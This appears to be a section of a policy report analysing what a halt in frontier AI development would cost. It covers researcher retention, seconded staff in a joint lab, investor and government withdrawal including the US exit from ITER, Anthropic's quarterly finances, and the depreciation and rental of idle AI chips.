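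According to the article, one full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, which helps explain why companies pay so much. Hiring someone who already knows which approaches fail can save far more than that person's salary. A headhunter estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining effort. A lab that lost five of them would have to recruit from the rest, most of whom presumably have jobs already, or train someone new on runs that the halt forbids. A lab's methods can also leak before anyone resigns, because some candidates describe them to rivals in job interviews. Losing the knowledge of people who leave is a separate problem from the difficulty of replacing them.

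All these people moved while their employers were still building models, so the figures reflect normal competition for researchers. A halt would cause additional departures.

A commenter on the *Employee Incentives* post doubts that this scarcity will last. The commenter argues that talent is scarce because only a few thousand people have ever had access to large clusters of chips, and that tens of thousands more will learn the work if there is demand for them. AI may also take over much of the work. Either change would make departures matter less, but labs that already hand much of their work to AI agents still compete fiercely for individual researchers. This is possibly because human attention is the bottleneck, which makes people who direct agents well more valuable.

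### Paying people to wait

The simplest way to reduce attrition is to pay people enough to stay. The *Employee Incentives* post suggests giving unhappy employees paid time off, for several years if necessary. A bonus paid only when work resumes would retain people better than a higher salary, because those who left early would lose it, although a rich competitor could compensate them for the loss.

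White's committee wanted to spend $200,000 to $300,000 a year on each person it kept at the collider. Keeping 100 AI researchers at the top Chinese package would cost $2.78 million each, or $278 million a year. Few labs would need to pay all 100 that much, and a large developer could afford it for a year. A public program might struggle to justify the expense while those researchers were doing little work.

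The form of pay also matters. One commenter on the post wants labs to pay mainly in money that keeps its value if capability research stops, because shares in future profits would lose most of theirs. Another suggests that labs buy back shares that employees already hold. The fear that shares would lose value is reasonable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay, but investors might react quite differently to a halt of unknown length.

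Some people would leave regardless of pay. Dean told Google that changing anything fundamental in a large company means overcoming a lot of inertia, and the group wanted to build something different. At DeepSeek, Liang relies partly on share options, but also on a shared goal and ample free time. Employees can often finish their assigned tasks in half a day and spend the rest exploring their own ideas. A halted lab could easily offer free time, but it would have more trouble offering a shared goal if that goal was to build the most capable models.

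### Moving people to safety work

Another commenter on the post suggests moving all staff to safety research, which would keep them busy and might end the pause sooner. The post's readers disagree about whether a lab could do this quickly. One reader can think of few large companies that have changed most employees' work within days or weeks, and suggests giving each employee a "pause role", a research team to join if a pause begins. This is difficult because which work is useful depends on what caused the pause.

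Another reader expects fewer problems, because software companies reorganize often and much of the work would hardly change. People who maintain servers or clean data can do the same job for a safety project. Only the researchers, a relatively small group, would need new projects, and good researchers probably have some safety ideas already.

Anthropic's reassignment of more than 100 technical staff in November 2026 suggests that reassignment can work at that scale, but the company already had large safety and security teams for them to join. A lab with only a handful of safety researchers would have too few people to supervise hundreds of new ones. Some of the newcomers would also dislike the work and stay only until they got a better offer.

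Restraint can also attract people. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. As chief executive, he has an interest in saying so, but a pause for good reasons could plausibly please some staff and attract sympathetic outsiders. It is less clear whether it would appeal to the pretraining specialists a restart needs most, because Anthropic's recruits chose a company that was building frontier models and might not have chosen one that had stopped.

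### Halting every developer at once

If every developer halts together, no rival can offer researchers the work the halt forbids. The *Employee Incentives* post lists pause commitments between companies among its remedies. Many AI employees seem to want something similar, judging by the summer's petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on July 28 has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Several of the OpenAI signatories work on pretraining, so a halt would idle them first.

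The signatories asked for the tools to pace AI development, not for a halt, and people who sign petitions are not typical of their colleagues. But someone who shares their view that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage might well resent a halt at one lab and accept the same halt across the industry.

A common halt would not stop staff from leaving, however. The collider's physicists had no equally powerful machine to move to, and about half of them left physics. AI researchers would still have offers for work that the halt allowed, such as building applications, and they could start companies. Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, resigned in March 2026 and began a start-up two months later. Its first funding round valued it at $2 billion, before it had a product or an announced name. A halt that covered only the largest training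 runs would leave such opportunities open, so it would do more to protect a program's lead over its rivals than to keep the program's team together.

### Seconded staff in a joint lab

A joint lab would probably employ some researchers directly and borrow others on secondment, where a university, company or government laboratory lends out an employee and keeps their job open. Similarly, many of the collider's physicists were never on its laboratory's payroll and stayed employed at a university or national laboratory, according to Physics Today. At Harvard, most of the professors involved could return to other projects, but two engineers lost their jobs, The Harvard Crimson reported in February 1994.

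Secondment would therefore do more to keep researchers employed in the field than to keep the team together. During a halt, they could return to a salary and real work at their home institutions, so they would have less reason to look for a new employer or leave the field. The joint lab would also save money. But its team would be spread over several countries, and each member would take on new duties. A university might not want to give someone up again in the middle of a project, and a government might prefer to keep its experts for a national program if the halt applied only to the joint lab.

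The founders could write into the treaty a duty to return named staff within perhaps 60 days of a vote to resume. That duty would not bind a researcher who had changed employers or did not want to move abroad again. Secondments also run for fixed terms. If they lasted three years and began at evenly spread dates, a third would expire during a one-year halt even if nobody resigned.

A joint lab would find it harder than a company to arrange retention pay. It would probably have no shares to give staff a financial reason to stay, and its members might insist on public-sector salaries. Retention pay for seconded staff would also need their home employers' agreement. Member governments could still promise a cash bonus on restart to a small group of direct employees, like the 100 people White's committee wanted to keep in Texas.

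The joint lab would be less exposed to rival offers than any company. Under Scholefield and colleagues' three plans, no other lab in the member states could build models above the threshold, so none could offer a researcher the same job, but employers in countries that had not joined still could. China, for example, is not among MacAskill's nine founding members, and developers there already pay millions for the right person.

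The founders could do most about safety work, because they can arrange it before hiring any researchers. They could write into the treaty that safety research continues when capability research halts, with its own budget and a guaranteed share of the chips. The lab could then assign each new researcher a role to take up during a halt and have them spend some weeks a year in it, so that they would already know the project and the people when a halt began.

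## Investors, lenders and member governments that withdraw

Member governments can use a treaty to promise safety researchers a budget, but they still have to pay it every year. A company's program depends instead on customers, shareholders and lenders, and a halt affects each group differently.

The financial effect of a pause depends largely on whether the lab stops training models or releasing them. If it stops training, it saves some money and still earns revenue from the models already on sale. If it stops releasing new models, its revenue stops growing, or falls if it also has to withdraw existing ones, and it must still pay for computing, power and debt.

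### What each halt does to a quarter's cash

The accounts Anthropic published before it listed on the stock market in November 2026 are detailed enough for a rough example. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion and costs of about $17.5 billion for July to September. About $2.0 billion of the costs was a non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. For simplicity, the example treats the other $15.5 billion as cash.

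PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 percent of its second-quarter revenue after paying to run its models for customers. At that margin, serving customers cost about $9.5 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $6.0 billion for training, research, staff and other costs.

The assumptions about the two halts are invented. In a training halt, the company can drop $2 billion of rented computing and loses no sales in the first quarter. In a release halt, it withdraws models that earn 30 percent of revenue and saves nothing, because its computing contracts continue.

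| Billions of dollars per quarter | No halt | Training halt | Release halt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Serving customers | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Training, research, staff and other costs | −6.0 | −4.0 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| Cash left over | +1.5 | +3.5 | −3.6 | −1.6 |

A training halt therefore leaves the company with more cash in the first quarter than continuing to train would. That advantage probably would not last, because customers would start moving to better models elsewhere. Once lost sales exceeded $2 billion a quarter, or about 12 percent of revenue, the company would be worse off than if it had kept training. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, which at a 44 percent margin is worth about $2.4 billion after serving costs. Missing one such rise would also cancel out the savings from the halt.

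Anthropic could pay for a long release halt with money it has already raised. Its listing raised $81 billion, the Associated Press reports, enough to cover a shortfall of $3.6 billion a quarter for more than five years. If all sales stopped and all costs continued, the same sum would last about five quarters. A joint lab with no commercial products would have costs and no sales revenue from the first day of any halt, and it would have no money from a share sale to draw on.

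### Contracts that outlast the work

The example holds costs constant, but Anthropic has committed to much larger ones. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, or about $45 billion a year if spread evenly, almost all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes the result as a race between revenue growth and a fixed computing bill.

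Some of Anthropic's contracts are easier to leave than others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traces several of them through suppliers' filings. Anthropic rents two clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Leaving costs $3.75 billion in rent during the notice period, so a pause of under three months saves nothing. A 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky is much less flexible. The owner, TeraWulf, will deliver about 401 megawatts of capacity there in 2027 and 2028, whether or not Anthropic is training models by then.

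A lab that cancels contracts to survive a halt also makes restarting more expensive. Anthropic told investors that computing capacity under short-term commitments currently costs it significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. If a lab gave up long-term capacity that cost $2 billion a quarter and later had to replace it at prices 50% higher, it would pay an extra $1 billion a quarter until it could negotiate a new long-term deal.

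### Why funders might not come back

Shareholders can't take back money that a company has already raised. They can only sell their shares to someone else, which lowers the price and makes the next round of fundraising more expensive. The main risk to a halted program is therefore that it can't raise new money, which a fast-growing lab needs in large amounts.

High valuations make this more likely because they depend on future growth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before the listing. PitchBook calculated that this price required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, while annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 50 to 60 percent a year to reach that range in four years. If a halt kept it flat for the first year, it would have to grow by 72 to 88 percent in each of the other three.

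If a pause delayed all of a company's future profits by exactly one year and changed nothing else, the company would be worth about 13 percent less to investors who wanted a return of 15 percent a year. Its value could fall much further if investors conclude that a rival will earn those profits instead.

Loans can become a problem before anyone misses a payment. Lenders often require a borrower's income to stay above some multiple of the payments due, such as 1.2. A data center owner with $1.3 billion of income a year and $1.0 billion of loan payments has a ratio of 1.3. If a halted lab gives up enough space to cut that income by 10 percent, the ratio falls to 1.17. The owner can still pay in full, but the lender may be entitled to demand better terms or early repayment, and the owner will be reluctant to build for the same lab again.

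Guarantees reduce some lenders' risk from a pause. One company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to capefearadvisors. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, most of the lenders' risk would pass to Broadcom. The lenders might therefore stay calm during a halt, but Broadcom might charge more for its next guarantee.

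Some funding can also stop without anyone deciding to withdraw it. InterCapital notes that up to $20 billion of Amazon's investment in Anthropic depends on milestones, and a halted lab could miss a milestone because of the halt. Other investors will have put their money elsewhere. A pension fund that limits its holdings in AI companies may have bought a rival's shares during the halt and may have no room left for the lab, even if the fund likes the restart plan.

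A lab that has halted once may also pay more to borrow, because lenders will think it could happen again. Suppose a lender wants an average return of 5 percent, and expects to recover only 60 cents of each dollar owed if a halt leads to default. The interest rate i must then satisfy

(1 − q)(1 + i) + 0.6q = 1.05

where q is the probability of such a default in a given year. If q is 5 percent, the lender needs to charge about 7.4 percent. If a first halt persuades the lender that q is really 10 percent, the rate goes up to 10 percent. On $35 billion of new borrowing, the difference is about $920 million a year.

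A short halt might instead reassure lenders by showing them that halts end. Anthropic had paused some training that summer, and its prospectus warned that it might "imminently" reach one of its own thresholds for accelerated AI progress, which could trigger extra safety rules. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares, so evidently neither the one brief pause nor the prospect of more restrictions deterred them.

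### Three weeks without the newest models

The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, is the closest case to a forced release halt at a leading developer. Anthropic received the US government's order on June 12, and it covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic kept selling its other models. It disputed the decision, arguing that the weakness that prompted it was narrow and that other public models could do the same things.

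Washington lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This gave rivals less chance to benefit from the restrictions.

The direct loss of sales was probably small. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion over the last 18 days of June. Even if the two models would have earned a fifth of that and no customers switched to an older Claude model, the company would have lost about $460 million, or 4 percent of the quarter's revenue.

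Longer-lasting damage is harder to rule out. Revenue grew by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter, which included most of the withdrawal, and by $5.4 billion in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same slowdown. If customers had just waited for Fable 5 to return, growth should have picked up in July. Some may have signed with competitors after a product disappeared overnight. But the company also paused some training that summer, and doubling revenue gets harder as the total grows, so the withdrawal is only one possible cause. The return to an operating loss has a clearer explanation, since Anthropic attributes it mainly to short-term computing and the donation charge.

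The withdrawal did not prevent a record share sale five months later, though Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Investors had good reason to stay calm because the withdrawal was short and affected two very new models. An order to withdraw every Claude model for a year would have threatened the income that pays for the computing contracts.

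### Why Anthropic's shares rose on the day of its delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model. Its shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading, according to Reuters, cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). They closed up 15.86 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The rise doesn't necessarily mean that investors like pauses, because a lot else was going on.

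The largest complication was a rumor that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that it spread over the preceding weekend and that the company did not confirm it. That Monday, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) attributes the surge mainly to this news and the rumors.

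The shares were also recovering from a slump. Moadel (2026) reports in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* that they fell 9 percent on November 24, to below their $83 IPO price, while the computing suppliers CoreWeave and Nebius each fell 8 percent. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), the shares reached a low of $73.85 that week and closed at $106.45 on Monday, November 30. More than half of that rise came before Monday, including a gain of nearly 11 percent on Friday, with no announced delay to explain it. The wider market also rose on Monday, with the Nasdaq Composite up 1.45 percent.

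The effect of a six-week delay would be hard to spot among such large movements. At a 15 percent required return, delaying all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks would reduce the company's value by about 1.6 percent. The shares had been trading for only seven days and had moved by several times that much on at least three of them. Investors might have liked the delay, or they might have disliked it and bought anyway because of the encryption news. The price shows only that the announcement did not cause a rush to sell.

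Investors can influence a halt without selling their stakes, because managers anticipate what investors will tolerate. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor, but Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Competition from rivals that don't have to wait at all could explain the gap just as well.

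### The United States and ITER

Governments can also withdraw, even though they have more money than investors and no share price to worry about. The United States withdrew from ITER, an international fusion experiment now under construction in southern France. ITER is meant to show that fusing hydrogen in a reactor can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia began the detailed design of the ITER fusion reactor in 1992 as equal partners, under a six-year agreement. By 1998 they had designed a machine that would produce 1,500 megawatts of fusion power and cost about $6 billion in 1989 prices. Congress had already cut the American fusion budget by about a third in 1996, and some American physicists had predicted that the reactor would lose heat too fast to reach its goal. When the agreement expired in July 1998, the other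 three partners extended it for three years, but Congress told the Department of Energy to pull out, and the project's design office in San Diego closed.

The remaining partners carried on from offices in Germany and Japan. By 2001 they had a smaller design with 500 megawatts of fusion power. The radius of its ring of fuel had shrunk from 8.1 meters to 6.2, and the expected cost had fallen by about half. The new machine would produce ten times the power used to heat the fuel, but the partners gave up the earlier aim of a reaction that sustains itself without outside heating. The American exit was only one reason for these changes. The partners had begun looking for a cheaper version before the exit was final, because none of them was eager to pay for the large one.

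President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin the negotiations. China and South Korea joined them that year and India in 2005, and the seven members signed the agreement to build ITER in November 2006. The European Union, as host, took on about 45 percent of the construction cost, and each of the others about 9 percent. The United States had been one of four equal design partners. It returned as one of six junior members, after the other three had settled the basic design without it.

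The net effect of the absence is hard to estimate. The United States lost influence and several years of experience in the joint design work, but it also avoided paying for that work and came back to a cheaper machine. It may have saved money overall. That was possible because three other partners had kept the design team together and paid for it. If a joint lab's members voted to halt all of its work, no partner would be keeping the team together and paying for it.

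The United States retreated a second time after the ITER treaty took effect in October 2007. Two months later, Congress gave the project $10.7 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for 2008, with nothing for building components. It added about $15 million midyear and provided $124 million for 2009. In the meantime, the American project office kept a small core staff and postponed orders to industry.

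Other members could not easily cover the gap, because each contributes mostly finished parts instead of cash. If one falls behind on a magnet, the rest have to wait for it or learn to build it themselves. The 2008 cut did limited damage because the American parts were not due for years. A missed payment to an AI lab would do damage sooner, since salaries and electricity bills are due every month.

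### Private money and treaty money

Under the ITER treaty, no member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, and the host can never leave. A member that withdraws still owes its full share of the construction cost, and one that leaves while the reactor is operating must also help pay to dismantle it. Shareholders, by contrast, can sell on the morning of a halt and owe the company nothing afterward.

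Congress nevertheless cut most of the US contribution in 2008 without withdrawing the country. Treaty penalties apply to members that withdraw, but a country whose legislature votes on spending every year can remain a member and underpay. A halt would make underpaying more tempting, because an idle lab has few achievements to show when the budget comes up. The risk also grows with the number of members. If each of nine governments had an independent 5 percent chance of missing its payment in a given year, the chance that at least one would miss would be 37 percent.

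When members withdraw from a joint lab, the share of the budget they paid matters more than how many of them leave. Under MacAskill's plan for such a lab, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. If it also paid 52 percent of the budget and Congress withheld the money for a year, the lab could lose more than the other eight members contribute together.

Private funders probably return faster than governments. Anthropic held a record share sale about five months after a government ban on its best models, although its investors had never really left. The United States stayed away from ITER for more than four years, and Spain left CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1969 and did not return until 1983. New investors can replace old ones within weeks if the price is low enough, but a joint lab can't easily replace a founding government, and admitting a new one may require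 negotiating a new treaty. However, a government that values the lab for security or prestige may keep paying through a halt that would bankrupt a company.

Longer funding commitments would help. The European Union plans its spending in seven-year budgets, which makes its share of ITER less vulnerable to a single bad year, though not to rising costs. The founders of a joint lab could also pay for a possible halt in advance. If the lab costs $10 billion a year to run and $5 billion a year to keep intact while halted, a reserve of $10 billion, or one extra year's contributions at the start, would cover a two-year halt. The founders could also suspend the voting rights of any member that falls behind on its contributions, along with its access to new models. This would hurt a government that wants the technology, but it would be a weaker penalty during a halt, when there might be no new models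 to withhold.

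## Chips and data centers that stand idle

Much of the money in a frontier program goes into chips. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that roughly two thirds of its capital spending in the latest quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and the rest to longer-lasting assets such as data center sites. A halted lab still owns its equipment or owes rent on it. It can lose money in four ways: the chips wear out, they depreciate in the accounts, better chips make them obsolete, and bills for power, buildings and reserved computing continue.

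### What stops when the machines are off

A chip nearly stops wearing out when it is switched off. In use, electric current and heat slowly damage its tiny wires and switches, and the damage speeds up steeply as the chip gets hotter. Good public data on failure rates is scarce. When bijowo1676 asked on the forum Hacker News whether AI chips wear out, another user guessed that between 2 and 10 percent fail within two or three years. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* offers better evidence that use matters. It quotes monitoring data in which the rate at which identical chips lost value varied by 30 to 45 percent between customers. Pumps and coolant still need some care if a cluster stands idle for months.

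Accounting depreciation, which spreads a machine's price over the years its owner expects to use it, usually in equal amounts, continues while the machine is idle. A $10 billion cluster with an expected life of six years adds about $139 million a month to its owner's expenses, whether or not it runs. This expense uses no cash, because the company paid for the machines at the start. But a long halt can bring a larger charge. Under American rules, a company must write equipment down to its market value if the cash it expects from that equipment falls below its value in the books (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

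Idle chips also become obsolete, since even a chip in perfect condition is worth less once a newer one does the same work for less money. Ornn, a company that runs a trading platform for computing time, argues in *On GPU Depreciation* that obsolescence causes most of the economic loss on AI chips and is extremely hard to predict. If the market value of the $10 billion cluster falls by 30 percent a year, the owner loses about $1.6 billion in six months, roughly twice the $833 million in the accounts.

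Fixed charges also continue during a pause, and switching the machines off saves only a little money on electricity. Google is to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). If each chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts and power costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $11 million a month, so switching everything off would save little more than 1 percent of the rent.

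The largest developers have taken on long commitments of this kind. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet, Google's parent, listed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. At the end of June, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun, according to the newsletter article *Microsoft*.

The loss caused by a halt is the work the lab's chips would have done, not the total of all four losses. A busy chip goes out of date as fast as an idle one, and its owner pays the same lease. A reasonable measure of the lost work's value is the rent that someone else would have paid for the chips.

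### How long AI chips stay useful

Six idle months use up a quarter of a chip's useful life if it stays competitive for two years, but only a twentieth if it stays useful for ten. The large cloud companies have to choose a useful life for their servers in their accounts, and *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the latest figures from their annual reports. These figures cover servers in general, and the filings do not list AI chips separately.

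| Company | Expected life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some | Cut some from six years to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Lengthened most to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Lengthened from four years to six in July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Lengthened from five years to six in January 2023 |

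Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* gives the date of Microsoft's change. Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of server life on the same day, in opposite directions. Amazon shortened its estimate, which added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

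Most of these companies once depreciated their hardware over three or four years (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, accused them of lengthening that period to inflate their reported profits. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, replied that older chips are put to new uses. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), last-generation chips spend their third and fourth years running trained models for customers, then handle internal processing and similar jobs into a fifth year or beyond.

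Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) doubts that older chips will find enough buyers at good prices, because a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months. The hourly rent of an H100, the Nvidia chip launched in 2022, had fallen from a peak of over $8 to $2.10 by December 2025. Data centers also have limited power, so at some point an owner earns more by replacing an old chip than by running it. According to the article, a chip might remain usable for five or six years but be competitive at the frontier for only one or two. In that case, a one-year pause would use up at least half the time a cluster can train leading models.

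Cooper is not persuaded that the official equipment lifespans are unreasonable. Companies replace equipment on different schedules, and one that overestimates how long its equipment will last has to correct its accounts later. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early.

Rental prices in 2026 favored the defenders. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier, because companies could not get enough of the newest chips (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). These measures differ, but all are above the price of the previous December. Newer chips rented for far more, with the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, reaching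 $9.52 in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

Even the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, was in demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that customers were renting 74 percent of the listed A100s in March and 90 percent in September, while the hourly price rose 20 percent.

These prices show that computing power was scarce in 2026, but they are weaker evidence of how long chips last. Rajgopal warns that a snapshot of such a thin, volatile market can mislead in either direction. The shortage supports the resale value of a halted lab's chips, but it also makes each month of leaving them idle more expensive.

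### Measured improvement and the cost of waiting

How quickly a chip becomes obsolete depends on how much more work newer chips do for the same money. Ornn calculated the cost of producing a million tokens (the word fragments that language models write) on rented chips kept fully busy. With Llama 2, an older open model, it was $0.26 on an H100 and $0.16 on a B200. With gpt-oss-120b, a newer one, it was $0.27 and $0.15. The B200 gave 1.6 to 1.8 times as much output per dollar as the H100, which was announced about two years earlier. Under more realistic loads, the advantage was 1.4 to 1.7 times. The full range, 1.4 to 1.8 times, corresponds to a gain in output per dollar of about 20 to 35 percent a year.

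The figures are for running models, and those for training may differ. They probably understate the technical progress, because rental prices for older chips had already adjusted to what those chips could do. The A100 produced the newer model's output at the lowest cost, $0.12, but that result combines measurements from different setups.

The newsletter *burry was right about the chips* repeats a much larger claim for the next generation, that Nvidia's Vera Rubin costs a tenth as much per token as Blackwell. Customers began running Vera Rubin systems in production in July 2026, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. If real workloads show even a third of the claimed gain, Blackwell chips could lose value quickly once Rubin is plentiful.

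Ornn also estimates prices for rental contracts of different lengths, which can replace the illustrative 30 percent. A five-year contract for a B200 costs 54 percent as much per hour as a one-month contract. This implies rents in the fourth and fifth years will average 31 percent of today's, a fall of about 25 percent a year. But a one-year contract costs 98 percent of the one-month contract's hourly price, so Ornn expects most of the fall to come after the first year.

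Suppose a cluster's market value equals the rent it will earn over the next five years. For B200s, the first six months then account for

(6 × 0.991) / (60 × 0.538) ≈ 18 percent

of that value, where 0.991 and 0.538 are the six-month and five-year prices as shares of the one-month price. They are only 10 percent of the time. The table applies this to a $10 billion cluster that stands idle from now on, next to the two simpler methods.

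| Method | Chip's age in September 2026 | Loss in six months | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal write-offs over six years | – | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Market value falls 30% a year | – | $1.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Ornn's prices, B300 | 1.5 years | $1.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Ornn's prices, B200 | 2.5 years | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Ornn's prices, H200 | 2.8 years | $2.1 billion | $3.7 billion |
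| Ornn's prices, H100 | 4.4 years | $1.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Ornn's prices, A100 | 6.3 years | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion |

Each chip's age is counted from its announcement. Ornn's prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them. The calculation leaves out interest and running costs, which would both give the early months more weight. Even so, the guess of 30 percent a year holds up fairly well, and the accounts understate the loss for every chip in the table.

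In a shortage, the loss can be much larger relative to what the lab paid. At Google's rate, 110,000 chips earn about $5.5 billion in six months. If the cluster had cost a hypothetical $10 billion to build, leaving it idle for that long would lose its owner more than half that amount in revenue, less a small saving on power and staff.

### Other work for the chips

All of these sums assume that the chips sit idle, which few labs would choose. Rajgopal distinguishes what a chip earns in its owner's business from what a buyer would pay for it. A halt can push those earnings close to zero while the sale price stays high, so the obvious move is to let someone else use the chip.

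SpaceX rented Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis, to Anthropic in 2026, although no halt had forced it to. SpaceX had merged with the AI developer xAI in February and struggled to use the site. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the site had slow connections to SpaceX's other data centers and a mix of chip designs. 虎嗅网 adds that this mix hampered the training of xAI's Grok models, and that the training moved to a second site.

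Anthropic was so short of computing that it had tightened customers' usage limits at peak hours (Alderson, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, 2026). In May it signed a contract to rent computing from SpaceX. SpaceX's listing documents describe the deal as a way to earn money from unused computing, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (IT之家, 2026). By late November SpaceX was making more than half of its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

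So a developer can earn a large income from chips it has no use for, at least in a year when chips are scarce. Returning to research looks harder. By mid-May xAI's pretraining team had shrunk to fewer than five people, from more than 20 a year earlier, 虎嗅网 reports. The rental deals can hardly have caused the decline, since they came at the end of it. But a lab with a thin research team and a profitable rental business has less reason to rebuild the team. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has called the Anthropic arrangement short-term and said the company may take the capacity back.

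How soon a halted lab could get its chips back depends largely on the terms of the lease. With a 90-day notice clause like the one in Anthropic's contract, the lab could have them back about three months after a vote to resume. Under a lease like Google's, which lasts until June 2029, it might have to restart on other machines.

A developer that pauses will not always find tenants for its idle chips easily. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* reports that at the end of November SpaceX was buying far more chips than it needed and looking for more large tenants. If several developers paused together, they would all offer capacity at once, and some of the usual tenants would have paused too.

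A lab that sells access to its own models can use its spare chips to serve customers instead of renting them out. Microsoft said in July that demand for its cloud still exceeded capacity and that it had quickly sold the extra computing it brought online that quarter. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) bases a proposal for slowing AI on this kind of shift. In its example, a company cuts capability research from 64 percent of its computing to 19 percent. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while safety and other research and the filters that screen for misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent, and the idle share stays at 7 percent.

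On these numbers the company would leave no computing idle, but customers would have to use more than two and a half times as much as before. They might well do so if the price were lower. Safety research could use some of the chips too, though probably not most, because it also needs people to design the experiments and read the results.

Whether a lab may use its chips in these ways depends on how the drafters word the halt:

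- **Serving existing models** is possible under a halt to training. It is not possible if the order also withdraws the models, as the US government's order of June 2026 in effect did for two of Anthropic's.
- **Safety research** can continue if the rule exempts it. A strict limit on training would stop experiments that need to train a new model, however good their purpose. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies spend all their computing on running models, which taken literally would leave none for such experiments.
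- **Renting out** works when the halt binds only one lab. An agreement among all developers would have to stop tenants from doing the forbidden work on rented chips, and someone would have to check. Renting to a rival outside the agreement would also speed up the rival.
- **No use at all** is possible after a government throws a kill switch of the kind MacAskill proposes, unless the founders have agreed which machines may come back on.

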